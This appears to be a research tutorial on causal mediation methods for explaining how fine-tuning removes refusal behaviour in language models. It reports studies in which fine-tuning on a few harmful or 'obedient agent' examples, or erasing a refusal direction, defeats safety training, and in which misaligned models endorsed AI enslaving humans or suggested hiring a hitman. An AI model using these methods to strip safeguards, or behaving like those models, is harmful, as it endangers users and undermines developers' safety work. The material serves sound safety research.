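# Standards of evidence for mechanistic explanations of why fine-tuning breaks safety

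## What happens to safety when a model is fine-tuned, and how do researchers look inside?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. People use it to make a general chat model better at one job, such as answering medical questions or writing in a house style. Studies have repeatedly found that a model trained to refuse harmful requests often starts to comply with them after fine-tuning, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Researchers have looked inside such models and found several internal changes that might explain why, but it is hard to tell whether a change causes the loss of safety or only accompanies it.

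### How a model learns to refuse

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It generates text by picking a token, appending it and repeating. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers. Pre-training sets these by making the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can write about nearly anything, including how to do harm, and has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests.

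Developers then train the model to follow instructions and to be safe. In instruction tuning, the model imitates sample answers, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, it receives rewards for the kind of answer people prefer. Some of the training data pairs harmful requests with refusals, so a chat model asked to help with a crime typically opens with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Here, *aligned model* means the model after safety training and before any further fine-tuning under study. The *fine-tuned model* is the same model after the further training that weakened its safety.

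Further fine-tuning works much like instruction tuning. Each example $i$ has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions), a user's message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that makes the target answers more probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Only the new examples enter the sum. If none of them contains a refusal, no term penalises the model for losing the habit.

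Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices, which it adds to selected weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and it can change the matrix's output along at most 32 directions.

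### How much safety goes missing

The usual yardstick is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a response judged unsafe. Researchers send the model a fixed set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each response:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests in } \mathcal{H} \text{ with an unsafe response}}{\text{number of requests in } \mathcal{H}}$$

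The word "attack" comes from security research, but the requests need not contain any trick, and in the fine-tuning studies they are often blunt. Some studies also use a finer measure, the *refusal margin*, which is how far the model's score for refusal words exceeds its score for compliance words at the start of its answer. The margin can shrink considerably before any refusal turns into compliance, which makes it useful for internal experiments. However, it measures harm only indirectly, since a model can begin with "Sure" and then write nothing dangerous.

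Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) brought the problem to wide attention with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on three kinds of data: openly harmful question-and-answer pairs, innocuous conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent", and two ordinary public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The "harmfulness rate" below counts only answers graded 5, so it is stricter than most versions of the ASR.

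| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 obedience examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. The obedience examples were arguably more awkward for AI companies, because none of the content filters that the team tried flagged them. The last two rows needed a new explanation because Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday tasks, whereas a model trained on harmful answers can be expected to give harmful answers. Qi and colleagues offered two guesses: the model forgets its earlier safety training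 as it learns something new, or helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so that training a model to be more helpful makes it less harmless.

Newer models still have this problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights, and gave it extra safety training until its ASR was 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, which amounts to 25 weight updates at their settings, raised the ASR to 85.7%. In the standard model, without the extra safety training, the ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

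These figures depend heavily on the training settings. When Guo and colleagues trained on the same 100 examples with LoRA, the model with extra safety training reached only 24.5%, and the standard one ended at 2.4%, below where it had started. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA figures rose to 58.8% and 44.8%. Qi and colleagues had already found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but extra passes through Alpaca did not necessarily. The language of the data also matters. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covers harmless data in nine languages and reports that compliance with unsafe prompts rose four-fold in some combinations of training and test language. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier researchers chose training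 settings more or less arbitrarily, and propose fine-tuning towards a definite capability goal before measuring safety. Their complaint seems fair, because the statement "fine-tuning breaks safety" covers both 25 large updates to all the weights and a careful LoRA run, and an internal explanation that fits the first may not fit the second.

### A second way to lose safety

Some fine-tuned models become misaligned but still refuse harmful requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to misbehave on matters unrelated to code. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, and models of this kind suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their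 husband. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure for a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data is called *emergent misalignment*.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues also compared their models with models that had learned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions, whereas the compliant models did what users asked and showed no comparable malice. A low ASR is therefore weak evidence about emergent misalignment, and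 an internal change that explains one of these failures need not explain the other.

Emergent misalignment has also appeared in a model that had only been pre-trained, so it is hard to describe as just the removal of safety training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews work in which a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the lowest possible rank, was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

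### Layers, activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. Write $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the list at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer then does two things:

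$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from this and earlier positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

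The intermediate values that a model computes from a prompt are called *activations*. They differ from prompt to prompt, even though the weights stay fixed while the model answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same prompt produces different activations afterward.

A "direction" is easier to picture if the residual stream has two numbers instead of 4,096, so that each prompt is a point on a map. If harmful prompts average (4, 1) and harmless ones average (0, 1), the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one is (4, 0), which points due east. How far east a prompt lies measures how strongly its activation carries whatever separates the two groups, while its north–south position measures something else, perhaps the language of the prompt. In a real model the arrow runs diagonally through thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

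Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed arrows of this kind from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions. For each model, they kept the one arrow that controlled refusal best with the least disturbance to other behaviour, called the *refusal direction*. In 13 open chat models, erasing this direction from the residual stream led the models to comply with harmful requests, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

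Later work suggests that the refusal direction is a convenient way to control refusal, but not the only one. According to the survey of earlier work in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they are geometrically distinct, but that steering with any of them has much the same effect.

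### Four tools

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the prompt is harmful, from a model's activations. It doesn't change the model's computation. On the map above, the probe would be a line between the two clusters.

In *activation patching*, researchers replace an internal activation in one run with its value from another run and measure how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the common case, where the two runs use different prompts. Researchers studying fine-tuning can instead give the same prompt to the aligned and fine-tuned models and copy an activation from one model to the other.

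*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour. Adding the arrow (4, 0) to a harmless prompt at (0, 1) moves it to (4, 1), in the middle of the harmful cluster, and the model may now refuse the prompt.

*Ablation* removes a component or a direction from the computation. The formula for removing the refusal direction is $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\mathsf{T}\mathbf{x}$, where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is that direction scaled to length one. It moves a harmful prompt at (3, 2) to (0, 2), changing only its coordinate along the refusal direction.

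### Five explanations, and too many suspects

With these tools and some others, researchers have arrived at rival accounts of what fine-tuning does to safety.

- The refusal direction drifts: Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recomputed it during training, saw it turn steadily away from its original orientation, and proposed this turn as a key cause of the lost refusals.
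- The output stage stops acting on an intact harm signal: in the account of Guo and colleagues, the fine-tuned model still carries the information that a request is harmful, but its last layers no longer convert it into a refusal.
- Training pulls the model back toward its earlier state: *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) treats safety training as a shallow displacement from what much larger early training phases established, so that later training tends to undo it.
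- A persona grows stronger: Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, argue that narrow bad data amplifies internal features of a misaligned character, which then shapes answers on every topic.
- Safety is entangled with general learning: Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, find no separate safety region that fine-tuning could spare, because the weight directions that most affect safety also most affect usefulness.

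More than one of these explanations could be true at once. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a pull toward the pre-trained state is compatible with its results but doesn't fully explain them, because models whose behaviour had returned to baseline still gave their earlier training data a higher probability than the original model did. *RefusalGuard* (2026) examines three possible changes and describes all of them as consistent with the observed loss of safety: activations for harmful prompts may move out of the region that triggers refusal, the region itself may change shape, or the new task may push the model along directions that refusal needs.

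That kind of consistency is easy to find. Full fine-tuning can change all eight billion weights of a Llama-3.1-8B, and with them about 131,000 residual-stream values at every token position (32 layers of 4,096). General ability changes too. In the run that raised the ASR to 85.7%, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 14 percentage points. In a comparison of one aligned model with one fine-tuned model, everything that changed did so together with the ASR. Measuring at several points during training helps only to a limited extent, because any quantity that grows steadily with training will track an ASR that also grows.

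Wang and colleagues started from 2.1 million internal features of GPT-4o and shortlisted the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The other 990 had also become more active, and some may well matter in combination, but the increase alone could not have identified the ten. Similarly, when a refusal direction rotates during training, the rotation may be how fine-tuning makes the model comply, or the same weight updates may cause the rotation and the compliance separately. A plot of the angle against the ASR could look identical in both cases.

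## What does it mean to say that an internal change mediates the loss of safety?

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) illustrates the same difficulty with an example that the statistician William Cochran used in 1957. Soil fumigants raise oat yields and also kill eelworms, which attack the crop. Yields may rise because fewer eelworms feed on the oats, because the fumigant helps in some other way, or both. If the fumigant works by killing eelworms, their number is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause produces some or all of its effect. Since the fumigant could work in both ways at once, the useful question is how much of the extra yield comes from the reduction in eelworms.

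When fine-tuning breaks safety, the cause is the change in the weights, the outcome is the loss of refusals, and the proposed mediator is an internal change, such as a different activation at one layer. The question of how much of the loss goes through that activation can have more than one correct answer.

### Four runs of one prompt

Causal mediation analysis starts from *potential outcomes*, the values the outcome would take under each combination of cause and mediator, including combinations that never arise on their own. The main definitions come from Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992) and Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001).

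Take one harmful prompt and one site inside the network. Write $a=0$ for the aligned model's weights and $a=1$ for the fine-tuned model's. $M(a)$ is the activation that the weights $a$ produce at the site, and $Y(a,m)$ is the refusal margin when the weights are $a$ and the activation at the site is $m$. Two of the four possible runs are ordinary. In the other two, researchers copy the activation from one model into the other, which is *cross-model patching*. Here is an invented example:

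| Weights | Activation at the site | Symbol | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | $Y(0,M(0))$ | +4 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | $Y(1,M(1))$ | −2 |
| Fine-tuned | Aligned | $Y(1,M(0))$ | +1 |
| Aligned | Fine-tuned | $Y(0,M(1))$ | +3 |

Each effect is a difference between these runs:

- The *total effect* (TE) is the whole change when the fine-tuned model replaces the aligned one: $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0)) = -2 - 4 = -6$.
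- The *pure indirect effect* (PIE) is the change when only the activation switches and the weights stay aligned: $Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0)) = 3 - 4 = -1$.
- The *pure direct effect* (PDE) is the change when the weights switch but the activation keeps its aligned value: $Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0)) = 1 - 4 = -3$.
- The *natural indirect effect* (NIE) is the change when only the activation switches and the weights are the fine-tuned ones throughout: $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0)) = -2 - 1 = -3$.
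- The *interaction* (INT) is the difference between the two indirect effects: $\text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = -3 - (-1) = -2$.

They fit together as follows:

$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT} = -1 - 3 - 2 = -6, \qquad \text{TE} = \text{NIE} + \text{PDE} = -3 - 3 = -6$$

A team that puts the fine-tuned activation into the aligned model will report that it "explains" one of the six points, or 17% of the loss, while a team that puts the aligned activation into the fine-tuned model will report three points, or 50%. Neither team has made a mistake. Their figures differ only because they swapped activations in opposite directions, using the same site, prompt and models.

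The gap between them is the interaction. In this example, the altered activation lowers safety by one point when the rest of the model is still aligned but by three points when the rest has changed too. The extra two points would vanish if either the activation or the rest of the model had not changed, so there is no arithmetic reason to credit them to one rather than the other.

Measures of how much of an effect is mediated can disagree as widely as 0% and 100%. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the drug's pure direct effect and its pure indirect effect through the protein are both zero. The drug still cures patients, but its entire effect comes from the interaction between the two.

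Percentages also mislead when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. If the natural indirect effect were +2 and the pure direct effect −8, the total would again be −6, and the share of the loss attributed to the activation would be −33%. It is safer to report the effects themselves in points of margin, with any percentage beside them.

### Holding the activation at a chosen value

Researchers can also force the activation to one value $m$ of their own choosing, such as zero, in both models and for every prompt. The difference that remains between the models is the *controlled direct effect* (CDE):

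$$\text{CDE}(m) = Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)$$

If zeroing the activation left the aligned model at +2 and the fine-tuned model at 0, the controlled direct effect would be −2. The pure direct effect in the example is −3 because it uses the activation the aligned model produces on that prompt rather than zero.

Pearl illustrates this with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, the drug does nothing, so the pure direct effect is zero. If we give the patient aspirin whether or not they take the drug, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the mediator at any value cannot block the paths that bypass it.

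An ablation study that zeroes the same component in both models and compares them measures a controlled direct effect. That is useful if the plan is to delete the component, but it doesn't show how much damage came from the component's change during fine-tuning.

### The same name for different quantities

Authors use these terms inconsistently. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" keeps the cause off, so it is the PIE here. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language models and followed Pearl. The convention here is from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which follows the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and uses "natural indirect effect" for the version with the cause on. Imai and colleagues call both versions causal mediation effects, write them as $\delta(0)$ and $\delta(1)$,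 and note that Robins called the first "pure" and the second "total". In the invented example, "the natural indirect effect" could therefore mean −1 or −3.

The choice of baseline model also matters. Suppose we treat restoring the aligned weights as the cause and measure how much of the recovery goes through the activation. The fine-tuned model is now the baseline, and putting the aligned activation into it gives a pure indirect effect of $1 - (-2) = +3$. This is the same experiment that gave the NIE above, with its sign reversed. A formula or a plain description of which activation went into which model avoids this confusion.

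### Why models are easier to study than patients

In medicine, researchers usually can't observe the mixed outcomes. To find $Y(1,M(0))$ for a patient, a doctor would have to give the drug while holding the aspirin at whatever dose that patient would have taken without the drug. Robins and Greenland proved that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each participant is observed both with and without the exposure, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Randomising the exposure along with a treatment that blocks the mediator doesn't separate them either if the exposure and the mediator interact.

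Mediation is much easier to study in language models because, as Vig and colleagues point out, researchers can run the same input as often as they like under any intervention. They can record the aligned model's activation on a prompt, insert it into the fine-tuned model and read off the margin, so they can measure all four numbers in the table. Researchers lose most of this advantage when they only observe an internal change across several training runs and never set it themselves. They must then assume *sequential ignorability*, which means that no unmeasured factor affects both the cause and the outcome or, given the cause, both the mediator and the outcome.

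### Three comparisons that share a vocabulary

Papers use the word "mediates" for at least three comparisons, each with a different cause.

A *prompt comparison* keeps a model's weights fixed and changes the prompt, for instance from a harmless request to a harmful one. It shows how refusal works in that model. Vig and colleagues used a prompt comparison to study a different subject, gender bias in models such as GPT-2. When they replaced "nurse" with "man" in sentences like "The nurse said that", the probability of "he" relative to "she" rose from about 0.14 to 13.1. They then measured how much of such changes went through individual neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step).

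A *model comparison* keeps the prompt and changes the weights, as in the invented example. It shows what makes two models respond differently, but the result applies only to that pair. Another run of the same fine-tuning, with the examples in a different order, could in principle remove refusals through a different internal change. Testing more prompts makes the estimate for this pair more precise but provides no information about other runs.

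A *training comparison* changes the training data or the training method, and each complete training run counts as one observation. For example, researchers could compare ten copies of a model trained on insecure code with ten trained on secure code. Here $a$ is the dataset, $Y$ might be the attack success rate of the finished model, and $M$ might be the angle by which the refusal direction has rotated. Any general claim that a kind of fine-tuning breaks safety through a certain internal change relies on this kind of comparison.

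A model comparison and a training comparison can lead to different conclusions about the same quantity. Suppose that both datasets turn the refusal direction by 20 degrees in every run, but only the insecure code makes the models misbehave. In the training comparison, $M(1) = M(0)$, so both indirect effects of the turn are zero, and the turn does not explain why the datasets affect behavior differently. In a comparison of the aligned model with one insecure-code model, the turn could still have a sizeable effect, because the aligned model's direction has not turned. For instance, the turn might cause misbehavior only in combination with something that the insecure code alone produces.

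The two comparisons also differ in whether the network's weights stay fixed. Suppose researchers copy the entire residual stream at one layer, at every token position, from one run into another. In a prompt comparison (with prompts of equal length), this reproduces the other prompt's output exactly, because the later layers receive all their information about the prompt through that stream. Finding that the stream mediates the whole effect is therefore trivial. In a model comparison, the later layers have different weights in the two models, so the output can still differ after a perfect copy. A study of fine-tuning has to explain that remaining difference too.

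### Why the refusal direction does not settle the matter

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by comparing a single finished chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They concluded from the effects of erasing and adding the direction that it is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". The result held in models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, which is good evidence that the direction strongly controls refusal in ordinary chat models.

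It leaves open what has happened in a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses. At least three situations would fit:

- Harmful requests no longer produce much activation along the direction. Copying the aligned model's value into the fine-tuned model should then restore many refusals.
- Harmful requests still produce the same activation along it, but later layers no longer respond. Copying the value across changes nothing, since it is the same in both models. Both indirect effects are zero and the whole loss is direct.
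- The activation and the response to it both survive, but fine-tuning has added a stronger push toward compliance by another path. The indirect effects are again zero.

Guo and colleagues propose that the output stage is broken, which is close to the second situation. Du and colleagues blame drift in the direction, which requires something more like the first. All three situations are compatible with everything Arditi and colleagues found, because the fine-tuned model may work differently from the chat models they studied.

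Arditi and colleagues also edited weights, changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none of them could write along the refusal direction. On 159 harmful requests, this edit gave Llama-2 7B an attack success rate of 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Removing the direction is therefore one way to make a model comply, but it doesn't follow that ordinary fine-tuning works this way. Fine-tuning may cause compliance through a different change, so researchers still have to check what happened to the refusal direction in the fine-tuned model.

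If the direction weakened in one fine-tuned model, we would still need to know whether it weakens in repeated runs and whether it weakens less when the model is fine-tuned on a control dataset that leaves safety intact.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl also sorts causal questions into three levels. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to refusal and explain which conclusions the evidence at each level supports.

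*Association* means that two things vary together when nobody intervenes. Researchers collect prompts, record whether the model refuses each one ($y$), and check whether a layer's representation $h$ predicts refusal, meaning $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If it does, they can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer could encode something else that affects both $h$ and the answer.

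In an *intervention*, researchers replace the representation $h$ with a value $\tilde{h}$, leave the rest of the computation alone, and compare the resulting refusal rate, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, with the usual one. The "do" means that the researchers set the value. A difference shows that intervening on $h$ changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

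*Counterfactual* questions are about a particular case. For example, if a prompt $x_0$ produced the representation $h_0$ and a harmful answer $y_0$, we can ask what change to $h_0$ would have made the model refuse. The answer applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the model works.

All three levels occur in research on fine-tuning. A plot of the refusal direction's angle against the attack success rate is associational. Swapping an activation and finding that the average margin rises is interventional. It is counterfactual to claim that the fine-tuned model would have refused a particular request if its activation had stayed as it was before training. The PIE and NIE are counterfactual by definition, since each combines one model's weights with the activation the other model would have produced on the same prompt.

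Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. They also regard most "counterfactual" claims based on activation patching as interventional, because a true counterfactual must hold fixed the unrecorded factors behind the original run. This seems too strict for a refusal margin in a model comparison. The prompt and the two sets of weights fully determine the margin, so rerunning the model with one activation replaced does give the counterfactual answer. Their warning is stronger when the outcome is a full answer sampled from the model, or when the claim is about a concept, such as the model's recognition of harm, and researchers have only an activation that they take to represent it. It also applies to training runs, where data order and other random choices affect the finished model.

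### "Necessary" and "sufficient" in numbers

The terms "sufficient" and "necessary" translate fairly directly to a model comparison. A changed activation is *sufficient* for the loss of safety if putting it into the aligned model reproduces the loss, so that the PIE is about as large as the TE. The change is *necessary* if undoing it in the fine-tuned model removes the loss, so that the NIE is about as large as the TE and the PDE is close to zero. In the invented example, the change is neither, because the PIE is −1 and the NIE is −3, while the TE is −6.

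But the conclusion depends on the outcome measure. Suppose the model refuses whenever its margin is above zero, and each run scores 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. The aligned model refuses at +4 and the fine-tuned model complies at −2, so the TE is 1. The aligned model with the fine-tuned activation still refuses, at +3, so the PIE is 0. The fine-tuned model with the aligned activation also refuses, at +1, so the NIE is 1. The same four runs that gave 17% and 50% now give 0% and 100%, so by this measure the change in the activation is necessary for compliance on this prompt but not at all sufficient. The attack success rate is an average of such yes-or-no scores, so studies that use it and studies that use the margin can reach different conclusions about the same mediator.

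Joshi and colleagues set a lower standard. They call a set of components sufficient if intervening on it shifts the model's output on average, so the one-point fall from +4 to +3 could pass. They also endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions, which in a model comparison means measuring both the PIE and the NIE.

In the work of Arditi and colleagues, the cause is a harmful request, so the phrase "necessary and sufficient" has to be translated separately. The sufficiency test adds the refusal direction to a harmless prompt's activation, which moves it roughly to where a harmful request would have put it, so this test is close to a PIE. The necessity test erases the direction, which sets the component along it to zero. That matches an NIE only if harmless prompts would naturally have a component near zero; otherwise zero is just a value the researchers chose. The tests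 also cover different parts of the model, since the team added the direction at a single layer but erased it at every layer. The results support a strong claim about control over refusal, but the two tests do not measure the same mediator.

More than one change can be fully necessary. If layer 10 passes an altered signal to layer 20, restoring the aligned activation at either layer may bring the refusals back. In that case, each layer has an NIE equal to the TE, and their shares of the TE add up to 200%.

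## When does a correlation across fine-tuning runs count as mediation?

When researchers fine-tune a model on several datasets, the runs with the largest internal change may also lose the most safety. This change is often measured as *drift*, or how far the model's activations moved during training. The correlation can support a claim of mediation only if nothing else explains why the high-drift runs became less safe. Researchers do not set the drift themselves, as they would in cross-model patching, so they have to argue that it varied independently of everything else that affects safety.

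### What researchers have to assume

Suppose each run trains on a control dataset ($A=0$) or a harmful one ($A=1$). $M(a)$ is the drift that the run would show after training on dataset $a$, and $Y(a,m)$ is the ASR it would have if it trained on $a$ and its drift were $m$. $X$ stands for whatever researchers recorded before training, such as the learning rate. Imai and colleagues define sequential ignorability as two conditions, which must hold for all values of $a$, $a'$, $m$ and $x$:

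$$\{Y(a',m),\, M(a)\} \perp A \mid X=x \qquad \text{(dataset condition)}$$

$$Y(a',m) \perp M(a) \mid A=a,\, X=x \qquad \text{(drift condition)}$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". The dataset condition requires that, among runs with the same recorded settings, the choice of dataset is unrelated to how unsafe or how prone to drift a run would have been anyway. A team would violate this condition if it started the harmful runs from a weaker checkpoint than the control runs and did not record the difference.

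The drift condition requires that, among runs with the same dataset and settings, the amount of drift is as good as random. If one run drifted more than another, there must be no reason besides the drift to expect more harmful answers from it.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis*, list two further assumptions alongside these. *Consistency* means that the recorded values are the potential values for what actually happened: if $A=a$, then $M=M(a)$, and if also $M=m$, then $Y=Y(a,m)$. This presupposes that "a drift of $m$" describes one definite state of affairs. Two runs could turn the activations by the same angle but in different directions, one affecting refusal and the other only the tone of the answers, in which case $m$ would not correspond to a single ASR.

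*Positivity* means that every relevant amount of drift has some chance of occurring with either dataset. If harmful data always produce large drift and control data always produce small drift, no run shows what harmful data would do with small drift.

Given all of this, Imai and colleagues prove that ordinary records are enough to work out the unobserved quantity, the average ASR after harmful training if drift had stayed as it would have been with the control data. When drift and settings take a limited number of values, the formula is:

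$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1,M(0))] = \sum_x \sum_m \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}1, M{=}m, X{=}x]\; P(M{=}m \mid A{=}0, X{=}x)\; P(X{=}x)$$

Researchers take the ASR of the harmful-data runs at each level of drift, then average it using the control runs' mix of drift levels. In practice, many studies fit two straight-line regressions instead:

$$M = \alpha_2 + \beta_2 A + \varepsilon_2, \qquad Y = \alpha_3 + \beta_3 A + \gamma M + \varepsilon_3$$

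The indirect effect is then $\beta_2\gamma$ and the direct effect is $\beta_3$. This reading assumes sequential ignorability, linear effects, and no interaction between the dataset and the drift.

### Why assigning datasets at random is not enough

Consider an invented experiment with 200 runs. A coin flip decides the dataset, and half the runs on each dataset use a high learning rate. The 100 runs on harmful data come out like this:

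| Learning rate | High-drift runs | Low-drift runs |
|---|---|---|
| High | 45 runs, ASR 60% | 5 runs, ASR 60% |
| Low | 15 runs, ASR 20% | 35 runs, ASR 20% |
| Both together | 60 runs, ASR 50% | 40 runs, ASR 25% |

All 100 control runs have an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, and 20 of them have high drift. The harmful-data runs have an average ASR of 40%, so the total effect of harmful data is 30 points. If the researchers ignore the learning rate, high drift seems to add 25 points among the harmful-data runs. Harmful data raise the share of high-drift runs from 20% to 60%, so the researchers would calculate a natural indirect effect of 0.4 × 25 = 10 points and conclude that drift mediates a third of the total effect.

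The drift mediates none of the effect. At either learning rate, the ASR is the same for high-drift and low-drift runs. The learning rate is a *confounder*, a common cause of the drift and the ASR. Random assignment balanced the learning rate between the two datasets, so the total effect of 30 points is correct, but it did not balance the learning rate between high-drift and low-drift runs. More runs would reduce the margin of error but would not remove this bias.

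Experiments on people have the same problem. Imai and colleagues reanalyse a study in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which framed it as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. The original researchers wanted to know whether the reports affected tolerance for the Klan by changing how concerned students were about public order. They could assign the reports at random, but not the students' attitudes. A conservative student might have been both more concerned about public order and more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever report they saw.

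Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser note that, in the terms used here, a randomised study can in principle enforce the dataset condition but not the drift condition. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, points out that if researchers also randomised the mediator, they would no longer see how the exposure changes it, which is half of what they want to know. The drift condition also compares what would happen to one run in two incompatible situations, after training on $a$ and after training on $a'$, so no data could prove that part of it false.

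The learning rate is an obvious possible confounder, since Qi and colleagues found that higher rates generally did more damage to safety. The length of training is another. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tunes GPT-4o and 12 open models, and its checkpoints show that the models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, so stopping early can teach the task without the misalignment. If longer training also moves the activations further, drift and misalignment will rise together even if neither affects the other.

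Researchers choose the learning rate and the number of steps before training starts, so they can control for these two confounders by holding both fixed or by comparing only runs with the same values.

### Confounders that fine-tuning causes

Other confounders arise only during training. The dataset affects how far the weights move, and a larger update can shift the activations and weaken refusals without the shift causing the weakening. Fine-tuning can also cause general forgetting, which changes activations broadly and weakens safety training along with much of what the model had learned. Answer format is a third possible confounder. A model that has learned to begin every reply with a numbered list has different activations at the start of its answer, and it may also be less likely to open with "I cannot".

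Adjusting for a confounder of this kind does not solve the problem. Suppose harmful data enlarge the weight update by 2 units. Each unit of update size adds 1 unit of drift and, separately, 5 points of ASR, and each unit of drift adds 10 points of ASR. The true indirect effect through drift is 2 × 10 = 20 points, the direct effect is 2 × 5 = 10 points, and the total is 30 points.

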